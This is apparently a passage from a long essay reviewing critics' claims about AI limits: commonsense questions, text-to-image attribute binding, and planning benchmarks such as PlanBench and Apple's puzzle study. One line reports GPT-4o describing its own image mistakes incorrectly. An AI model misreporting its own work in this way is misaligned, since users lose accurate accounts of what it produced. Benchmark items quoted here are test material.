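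A single right answer from these models proved little, because the next answer to the same question might be wrong. According to *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It said yes twice, said no once, and once asked whether he had a TV. Smith concluded that such programs don't know what any of the words mean.

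In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus granted that the models were improving but said they still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. They disagreed about whether fixing individual failures would fix the underlying weakness.

### What text alone can teach

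Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text would be enough. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and the things people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A system trained only to predict text is given the expressions but never the intents, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation between the two.

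They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what one of them will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can make small talk, and when the other islander describes a catapult she has built from coconuts, it can say "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to real bears and sticks.

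Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the question from their octopus thought experiment, in which someone with only sticks asks how to fend off a bear. One of its suggestions was "Take one stick and punch the bear". They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Its answers included seven, six and ten, but never eight. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

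That last claim was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and its developers had announced in May that it could do three-digit arithmetic. Bender and Koller acknowledged that some text contains more than form, such as computer code, which often comes with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. They thought a developer would have to equip the learner to recognize such pairs, but nobody had equipped GPT-3 to recognize sums.

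The chatbots of 2026 give sensible advice about bears, but that doesn't settle Bender and Koller's argument about meaning, so it gets no verdict here. These chatbots have also learned from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach meaning. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* adds that their scenarios are "illustrative, not diagnostic", so a useful reply wouldn't settle whether the octopus understood it. But the practical prediction that the octopus would be no help looks weak, because an octopus that had read the whole internet would know a lot about bears, sticks and rope, even if it couldn't recognize a bear by sight.

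LeCun made a similar claim that is easier to test. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed that no text anywhere explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. (His better-known argument, that a language model's errors compound, came later.)

ChatGPT came out that November and answered correctly when people tried LeCun's question. These tests were informal, but they are good evidence because the original ChatGPT handled only text and is unlikely to have memorized his example, since most of its training data was older than the interview. People write constantly about cups on trays and passengers on trains, and a model that picks up the general pattern will predict such passages better. LeCun seems to have assumed instead that a model can learn a fact only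 if someone has written it down.

These older models are better evidence about whether text alone can teach everyday facts, because the latest models also train on images. The older models met both Bender and Koller's arithmetic challenge and LeCun's table challenge.

### Nonsense questions and a stubborn man

Hofstadter, who had been right about the Winograd test, wrote in The Economist in June 2022 about nonsense questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also answered that fried eggs usually have toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about.

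Within days, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, reported that the same model could pick out nonsense questions if the prompt warned that there might be some. So GPT-3 could often detect absurd questions, but by default it answered them as if they made sense. Today's chatbots usually object without a warning, though they still sometimes accept a false premise, as people do. When Google's researchers tested the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* on people, three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

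Hofstadter changed his mind about AI within about a year. In a 2023 podcast interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing, which he found traumatic, and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. He had always thought machines might rival human intelligence in principle, but had considered that too far off to worry about.

In March 2023, the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull argued in the New York Times that systems like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain. One of their examples was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that there's no point in talking to John. They wrote that a program "may well" take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, because it might treat the sentence like "John ate", which means that John ate something.

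They didn't report trying the sentence on a model, so there is no recorded failure to compare with later results. The chatbots of 2026 interpret it correctly and can explain how it differs from "John ate". They might reply that this isn't a real explanation, but they gave no test for one, so the prediction can be scored only on the example, which the chatbots get right.

### Whether the weakness went away

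*Humanity's First Exam* is a better check on current models than these well-known examples. It contains new questions modeled on embarrassing AI errors shared on social media, and includes only those that at least one of several leading models got wrong in mid-2026. The questions come in families of four. Four people tried the first question in each family without any tools, and the family was kept only if at least three of them solved it. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

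The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. The people averaged 91% on the first questions, so the best models now do at least as well as a person working without tools. The benchmark's main measure is much stricter, because a model gets credit for a family of questions only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Nobody tested people this way, so there is no human score for this measure.

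The two scores together reveal what kind of errors a model makes. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had fallen at random, its chance of getting sixteen answers in a row right would have been:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

The best model actually managed this for 92.4% of the families, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Weaker models were less consistent. On average across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

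Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. People did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving math and logic, while the models did the opposite. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did more reasoning, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% for math and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% for vision.

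None of the critics' examples in this section involved a picture. On text-only questions, the nine best models got all sixteen answers right for 83% to 97% of the families. Their remaining errors include one that Marcus would recognize, in which a model gives the textbook answer to a famous riddle even when a crucial detail is different. This error and the acceptance of false premises together accounted for 8% of all the wrong answers.

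These results slightly understate the models' ability, because the benchmark's makers chose questions that models had failed. Only four of the 136 families are about everyday physical knowledge, the subject of many of Marcus and Davis's questions, so the benchmark can't measure that knowledge very precisely.

The claim that language models fail at everyday questions has narrowed to the claim that they answer them unreliably, especially when they have to interpret a picture. Their trouble with pictures doesn't support the claim that models can't learn enough from text, because these models have also been trained on images.

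## 2022: Images that mix up objects and their attributes

Critics also tested programs that turn a written description into a picture. OpenAI announced the best known of these, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. Its pictures could be stunning, but when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, it often mixed up the colors. People who asked for a horse riding an astronaut tended to get an astronaut riding a horse, and Marcus named an essay after that request.

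In both cases DALL-E 2 combined the right elements wrongly, which is a failure of compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts and the way they fit together. The cubes also show a failure of attribute binding, which means attaching each property to the right object. Marcus had made a similar complaint about language in 2018, arguing that networks treated sentences as flat strings of words.

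### The tests of 2022

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), Marcus, Davis and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, tested the system on fourteen deliberately hard prompts they had designed, with ten pictures for each. Five prompts produced at least one completely correct picture, but none produced ten.

One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding the ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and something with many legs, but none got more than one of the relationships right. Another prompt described a pear cut into seven pieces. One picture showed seven pieces, but they couldn't all have come from the same pear.

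The team also found that when a prompt named only two or three objects, DALL-E 2 almost always drew all of them. A property in the prompt usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. They added that a graphic artist can pick the best of ten pictures, but a system for safety-critical work has to meet a much higher standard.

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), Harvard psychologists Conwell and Ullman ran a larger test with simpler prompts. They combined 15 basic relations, such as "under", "pushing" and "helping", with randomly chosen objects and characters to make 75 prompts. They collected 18 pictures for each prompt and had 169 people mark the ones that matched. On average, people accepted only 22% of the pictures, including 28% for actions such as pushing and 17% for physical relations such as "under".

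DALL-E 2 did much better with familiar scenes. People accepted 87% of its pictures of a child touching a bowl but only 11% of its pictures of a monkey touching an iguana. It could also draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that it was probably relying on combinations from its training pictures and hadn't learned the relations. The two "touching" prompts are good evidence for this because they differ only in their characters and objects, but five prompts per relation are too few to measure the effect of familiarity precisely.

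### Why the colors end up in the wrong place

DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a caption. The more similar the two lists, the higher the pair's score. Training uses a large batch of n pictures with their captions. If sᵢⱼ is the score of picture i with caption j, training adjusts the networks to increase this probability:

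P(caption i | picture i) = exp(sᵢᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)]

The probability is high when the right caption scores well above every other caption in the batch. Most of the others describe something unrelated, such as a wedding or a bowl of soup. CLIP can therefore match a picture to "a red cube on top of a blue cube" from the words "red", "blue" and "cube" alone. It would need the word order only if the batch also contained "a blue cube on top of a red cube", which rarely happens. Researchers call a system that ignores word order a "bag of words".

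Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues tested this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). They shuffled the words in captions, and most models still matched captions to pictures almost as well as before. They also had models choose between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and one with the properties swapped, so that the cat was open and the door was crouched. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

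Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on that test, so not all networks that handle pictures and text share the weakness. But even BLIP once gave an 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse". When the researchers added reordered captions to the training as wrong answers, performance improved significantly. That supports their explanation, because the networks learned word order once the training penalized them for ignoring it.

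Winoground, a test in the style of the Winograd schemas, uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Each of its 400 cases has two captions and two pictures, and a model passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, or 16.7%. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported 85.5% for people, 8% for CLIP and 14.5% for the best model. A model can score below chance if it favors one picture whichever caption it gets, because it then fails the case every time. Some cases also require knowledge of the world, so Winoground tests word order less directly than the swapped captions do.

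DALL-E 2 turned a prompt into CLIP's numbers for the text, converted those into numbers for a picture, and drew the picture from them. Its developers already suspected that drawing from CLIP's numbers caused the color mix-ups. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) reports that DALL-E 2 was worse at the two cubes than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model that didn't draw from CLIP's numbers. When the developers ran existing pictures through CLIP and had DALL-E 2 redraw them, the colors often switched objects, even though no text was involved. CLIP may not be the only cause, however. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP fails to match properties to objects when it compares text with pictures, but not within the text or the picture alone.

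Many other generators, including the widely used Stable Diffusion, have a second weak point. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time, and at each step every patch of the picture takes in a weighted mixture of the words:

text information for patch p = aₚ₁v₁ + aₚ₂v₂ + … + aₚₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ represent the words of the prompt, and the weights a, which add up to 1, set how much each word affects that patch. This mechanism is called attention. Suppose the prompt is "a red car and a blue bicycle". A patch that is becoming part of the bicycle should draw mainly on "bicycle" and "blue", but the formula also allows weight on "red". If "red" gets some weight, the bicycle may come out partly red.

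### How a program marks a picture

Automated benchmarks let researchers measure these problems in thousands of pictures. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) used 553 short prompts in six categories: a single object, two objects, counting, color, position and attribute binding. To score a picture of a red bench and a blue cow, a program first uses an object detector to outline both. It then crops the picture to each object in turn and grays out the background, so that CLIP can choose the object's color without confusing it with the other object. For position, the program compares the centers of the two objects, and for counting it adds up the detections. A picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right.

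The program's judgments matched people's on 83% of pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88%. The best model of 2023, IF-XL, scored 61% overall. No model scored above 35% on attribute binding or 15% on position.

T2I-CompBench++ covers more kinds of prompt. Its 8,000 prompts include shapes, textures, actions and complex scenes, according to *CCG Diffusion* (2026). Object detectors score counts and two-dimensional spatial relations, with depth estimates added for relations such as "behind", according to *CoBind* (2026). A model that handles both images and text scores actions and complex scenes.

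Automatic marking has become less reliable as the pictures have changed. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people re-mark GenEval pictures from eight models. People passed 96.7% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana), but the GenEval program passed only 82.1%. In one case its detector, trained on ordinary photographs, failed to find a dining table. Similarly, *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 judged correct 190 of 227 pictures that the GenEval program had failed.

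Kamath and colleagues also wrote 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten details to get right. One was "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". The table gives the percentage of pictures that people judged correct on each benchmark, with a language model expanding the prompts for all but the two oldest models:

| Model | Released | GenEval | GenEval 2 |
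|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 56.6% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 92.8% | 19.0% |
| Flux.1 | 2024 | 95.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 94.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 96.7% | 32.3% |

### What improved the pictures

Developers first replaced CLIP's text network with a stronger one. Google's Imagen, announced a month after DALL-E 2, used the language model T5. T5 was trained only on text, where word order constantly matters. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) notes that Imagen got worse at specific colors and positions when its developers used CLIP's text network instead.

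A bigger image network also helped. IF-XL and its two smaller versions all used the same T5 text network, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the attribute binding score rose from 14% in the smallest version to 35% in the largest. The position score stayed between 10% and 15%.

Another approach is to correct the attention while the picture is forming. *Predicated Diffusion* (2023) turns a prompt into logical statements, such as "wherever there is a bicycle, there is blue", and nudges the unfinished picture toward satisfying them. *CCG Diffusion* supplies a grammatical analysis of the prompt. Such methods add some of the explicit structure that Marcus thought networks lacked, and they can work with an existing generator, but they can't always make up for a weak text network. The method in *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) improves pictures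 of rare combinations but still sometimes puts properties on the wrong objects, which the paper attributes to CLIP.

OpenAI improved the training captions for DALL-E 3 in 2023. Captions on the web often name the subject of a picture but leave out where things are or what color they are, so OpenAI trained a model to write detailed captions and used them for most of the training. When people used DALL-E 3, a language model expanded their short prompts into the same detailed style. In Kamath and colleagues' study, expanding prompts raised Flux.1's score on GenEval from 73.1% to 95.3%.

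In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, so the network that interpreted the request also produced the picture. Marcus found it "markedly better than DALL-E 2" in informal tests. GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on it, a task close to the original problem with the cubes.

More recent systems plan a picture before making it or check it afterward. The model in *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) sets each object's position before generating the image. Its results on T2I-CompBench were comparable to those of Nano Banana Pro, a leading Google model. *DraCo* (2025) makes a rough draft first, and *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes a model that checks and edits its own pictures.

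### The hardest prompts of 2026

For *GenOlympiad* (2026), Hu, Bell and Zheng collected 801 prompts that they expected the best models to fail. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Another asks for 23 dice whose visible faces add up to 131. To score the dice image, a model draws a box around each die and reads its number, and an ordinary program counts the dice and adds the numbers. The automatic scores matched people's judgments on about 95% of questions.

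These are the percentages of prompts that four set-ups got completely right, overall and in three of the nine categories:

| System | Overall | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | Contrary to common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 17.1% | 11.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 23.0% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% | 24.3% | 12.5% | 33.0% |
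| GPT-6 Astra drawing with code | 40.5% | 40.8% | 26.7% | 38.4% |

Nano Banana Pro did best of the image generators working alone. GPT-Image-2.5 is the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5, which came out in September 2026. By then, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Most of those requests were presumably far easier than these prompts, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the models perform in everyday use. The results also leave out pictures that the marking system couldn't analyze.

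Some of the failures have more to do with reasoning than with drawing. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the dice, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 6.5% alone and 55.8% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. The image model could evidently draw many of the answers once a language model had worked them out. On spatial prompts, the score fell with rewriting.

GPT-6 Astra made its pictures by writing a web page with a program that drew them, and a program can easily place exactly 35 objects. Its pictures were less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for looks against 5.51. The hybrid system did best on exact instructions, which fits Marcus's view that neural networks need symbolic tools. But a language model wrote the program, so a neural network also worked out what to put where.

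### Which failures remain

**Color binding.** Image generators now meet this test for two objects. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 96.7% overall on GenEval, which averages six categories, so its shortfalls in those categories add up to about 20 percentage points. Even if every failure had been in color binding, it would still have scored about 80% there, compared with 35% for the best model of 2023. Generators still make color mistakes in more crowded pictures. Kamath and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors in color, material and pattern came from giving one object's property to another. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) also reports that generators often fail to produce the right number of objects in the specified colors.

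**Spatial relations.** By the same arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores at least 80% on simple positions, where no model had managed more than 15% in 2023. Longer prompts are harder. On GenEval 2, Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60%. Models also had trouble with verbs such as "chasing", where it matters who does what to whom. Today's generators can put the horse on top of the astronaut, but this is weak evidence because the prompt has been famous since 2022. This challenge is narrowed, because models usually get simple arrangements right but often fail on more complicated ones.

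**Counting.** The best models can now handle the numbers two to four, which are the only ones GenEval tests. GenEval 2 goes up to seven, and counting was one of the models' weakest skills on it. GenOlympiad uses larger numbers and exact measurements, and no image generator working alone got more than 17.1% of its prompts right. Producing the images with code works better, but even GPT-6 Astra failed on most of the prompts. The verdict is "narrowed."

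**Scenes with many constraints.** Some of the difficulty here is simple arithmetic. Qwen-Image got 85.3% of individual details right on GenEval 2. If its errors were independent, its chance of getting all the details right in a ten-detail prompt would be:

0.853¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

The actual results were worse, with the four newest models averaging close to zero on the most complex prompts, perhaps because long prompts include more of the counts and relations that models find hard. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports the same pattern on another benchmark. Nano Banana scored 85.7 out of 100 on prompts with many objects, 77.9 on those with many properties and 72.6 on those with many relations. Such scores depend partly on how the images are marked, since Qwen-Image got 79.6 for properties on the public leaderboard and 91.0 in the researchers' own evaluation.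 The challenge is narrowed, because models can now draw some scenes with many constraints but still fail on most of the hardest ones.

**Negation.** Marcus and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a couple in evening wear caught in a downpour "with no umbrellas". Six of the first ten pictures were right. Two slightly reworded prompts produced five and then two correct pictures out of ten, and the rest showed an umbrella. Treating the prompt as an unordered set of words would explain this, because "no umbrellas" still contains "umbrellas". A language model that rewrites the prompt can leave the word out, so current systems may well do better. But the challenge still stands, mainly because none of the benchmarks described here has a category for negation, so none can show reliable success. That verdict could change quickly.

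**Unusual numbers of parts.** In mid-2025, after Alexander declared victory in a bet about image prompts, Marcus replied in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* with a harder request. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor with a bicycle that had no wheels. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Three more attempts had similar errors, and GPT-4o described its mistakes incorrectly.

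Almost every dog in the training pictures has four legs, so an image generator must go against a very strong pattern to draw one with five. Standard tests rarely check whether it can. Ghosh and colleagues noted that their object detector could count people but not the fingers on each hand. The closest category in GenOlympiad covers scenes that defy common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. No set-up in the table got more than 38.4% of those right.

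There is no well-known re-run of Marcus's prompt on a 2026 model, so this challenge still stands. But the evidence is only four attempts with one model, which is now old. GPT-Image-1, the version of GPT-4o's image generator that OpenAI offered to developers, scored 5.2% on GenOlympiad, about a third of GPT-Image-2.5's score. Marcus also predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The many failures on GenOlympiad suggest that they were still easy to find in the fall of 2026.

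## 2022: The claim that language models cannot plan

Planning, like drawing a scene, requires putting familiar parts together correctly, but a program can check a plan much more exactly than a picture. In 2022, Kambhampati's group began testing language models on planning problems, some of which involved only three blocks.

### What a planning problem is

A classical planning problem has a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it. Taking the action deletes some facts from the list and adds others:

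new state = (old state − deleted facts) + added facts

A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, with every action's preconditions holding when its turn comes.

The usual example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can only take a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose an orange block is on a red one, a blue block is on the table by itself, and the goal is to have red on blue and blue on orange. This plan works:

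1. Unstack orange from red.
2. Put orange on the table.
3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on orange.
5. Pick up red.
6. Stack red on blue.

The task is difficult because the two parts of the goal interfere with each other. A planner that puts red on blue as soon as red is free achieves half the goal, but must then take red off again before it can move blue.

### Kambhampati's claim

According to *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, autoregressive language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". Kambhampati accepted that models know a lot about planning and can outline, for example, what usually goes into a wedding. He thought people mistook such outlines for real plans because nobody tried to carry them out step by step, which is when the steps interfere with each other.

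His explanation was that models retrieve something close to a plan they have seen. He added that a model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it can't be doing principled reasoning. In a footnote, he excluded cases where the model is asked to write out its steps, because that changes the nature of the prompt. This exception became important once companies trained models to routinely write out their steps.

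Other researchers hoped that models could at least correct their own plans, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Kambhampati replied that this difference in difficulty doesn't matter for a system that only retrieves. When his group had GPT-4 criticize its own solutions to problems similar to map coloring, its results got worse because it rejected correct answers.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

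*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests the claim with eight kinds of task, including producing a plan, checking one and replanning after an unexpected event. The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Each prompt gives all the rules and one solved example, and a program checks the answer. InstructGPT-3, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved 6.8% of the problems, and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. When GPT-4 had to judge whether a plan worked and identify any fault, it was right 58.6% of the time.

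The group also disguised the problems by renaming the actions and conditions. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) shows a version in which the four actions are called attack, feast, succumb and overcome, and an object can be attacked only if it has the properties "province" and "planet" and there is "harmony". Another version uses random strings as names. Although the logic was unchanged, GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%, and none of the other models the group tested before September 2024 reached 5%.

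This drop was the key evidence for Kambhampati's claim. GPT-4's 34.3% on the ordinary problems could have come from imperfect planning or from memorized examples of Blocksworld, a standard textbook problem. Renaming should make little difference to a system that works from the stated rules, but it removes the familiar words that guide a system relying on memorized plans.

The drop isn't conclusive by itself, since strange names would probably confuse people too. But the group also gave GPT-4 a translation of the strange names back into the ordinary ones. If it could translate the problem and then plan, its score should have returned to about 34%, but it reached only 10%.

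### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week of its release in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. They called it an "approximate reasoner" and its predecessors "approximate retrievers".

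Despite the improvement, o1-preview scored only 23.6% on 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks. When the group made 100 of the small problems impossible, the model recognized 27 as impossible and produced a complete but necessarily wrong plan for 54. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

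Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight areas, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and gave the models no tools. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest conventional planner in the comparison, had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The table shows how many problems each system solved:

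| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems after the renaming. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized Blocksworld and three other areas from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. But in the four areas it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer in total, which is strong evidence against the idea that it only retrieves plans from memory.

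The model's advantage over the planner was uneven. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, against the planner's 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against 31. It also used far more computing power. The models ran on large clusters of graphics chips, while the planners had half an hour on one processor core per problem and often needed only seconds. Disguised problems take a lot of extra reasoning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a smaller open model, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve one.

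On very large problems, the models can also be faster than conventional planners. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in about 102 seconds each, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its five-minute limit. The researchers chose problems that would strain conventional planners, so this isn't a typical comparison. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100 target blocks, but it solved only about 58% of that series. When two target blocks shared a tower, so that the parts of the goal interfered, its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

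Models are weaker on some other kinds of planning. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 49.8% of the planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), which involve knots, enclosures and similar spatial relations. On a smaller set, the best model scored 59.8% and people scored 99.9%. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models had to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, and GPT-5 and its rivals succeeded on fewer than 30% of the hard cases. Their strategies were sensible, but they often went in loops after a wrong turn. Newer models may do better.

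### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a study from Apple revived the skeptical case. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Blocksworld and three other puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
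- **Checker jumping:** swap red and blue checkers along a line with one empty space.
- **River crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.

Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves. In the river crossing, it mostly began at three pairs, which take only 11 moves. As the models approached this point, they wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The study concluded that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

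The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. Marcus dismissed it for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But its objections still need answers, because one was right and another was partly right.

The first objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for n disks takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens, so a 64,000-token limit allows at most twelve disks. The objection therefore holds for thirteen or more disks, cases that Apple's researchers removed from their revised paper. It can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move came at around move 40. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela,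 Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still had trouble at around eight disks.

The second objection, about the river crossing, was correct. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet Apple's researchers had counted these cases as failures. They removed these cases too, and pointed out that the models had already collapsed at three pairs. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs, and took 100 pairs across when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few moves are safe. The early collapse was therefore a weakness of particular models, and the number of people was a poor measure of difficulty.

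Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. Apple's researchers answered that such programs are probably in the training data and that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. The programs show that the models could write the method as code, but not that they could work through the moves without running code.

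The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of planning, because anyone who knows the method can make each move without looking ahead. It mainly tests whether a model can follow a procedure without making mistakes. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a build-up of small random errors explains the collapse better than a failure of reasoning does. A system that split the work into many short steps has since made over a million moves without a mistake.

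*beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* noted that larger models had already overcome many of the limits reported in earlier studies. Later models have now passed Apple's collapse points too. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-5 produced a valid plan with 1,729 steps. Apart from the impossible crossings, Apple's measurements were broadly right for the models of early 2025, but they were weak evidence of a fundamental barrier.

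### A model with a checker

Kambhampati's own proposal, LLM-Modulo, has a separate program check the model's plans and return any errors. Any plan that passes is correct if the checker has an accurate description of the problem, but the model may never suggest a correct plan. In his group's early tests, the method solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10% of the renamed version, because the model rarely suggested plausible plans.

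It worked better with a stronger model. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave o1-preview a checker and raised its score on the large Blocksworld problems from 23.6% to 98.2% in seven rounds. If the model had simply made seven independent attempts, it would have solved at most:

1 − (1 − 0.236)⁷ ≈ 85%

The rest of the gain must have come from the feedback. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the score rose from 12.7% to 43.6%. Seven independent attempts could have reached 61% by the same formula, so the model probably could not solve many of those problems however often it tried. Using the checker also raised the cost from $52 to $139 for Blocksworld and from $43 to $203 for Sokoban.

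A checker can also make a cheap model competitive. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 rounds of checking scored 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone scored 94% for $2.70.

### How much of the claim survives

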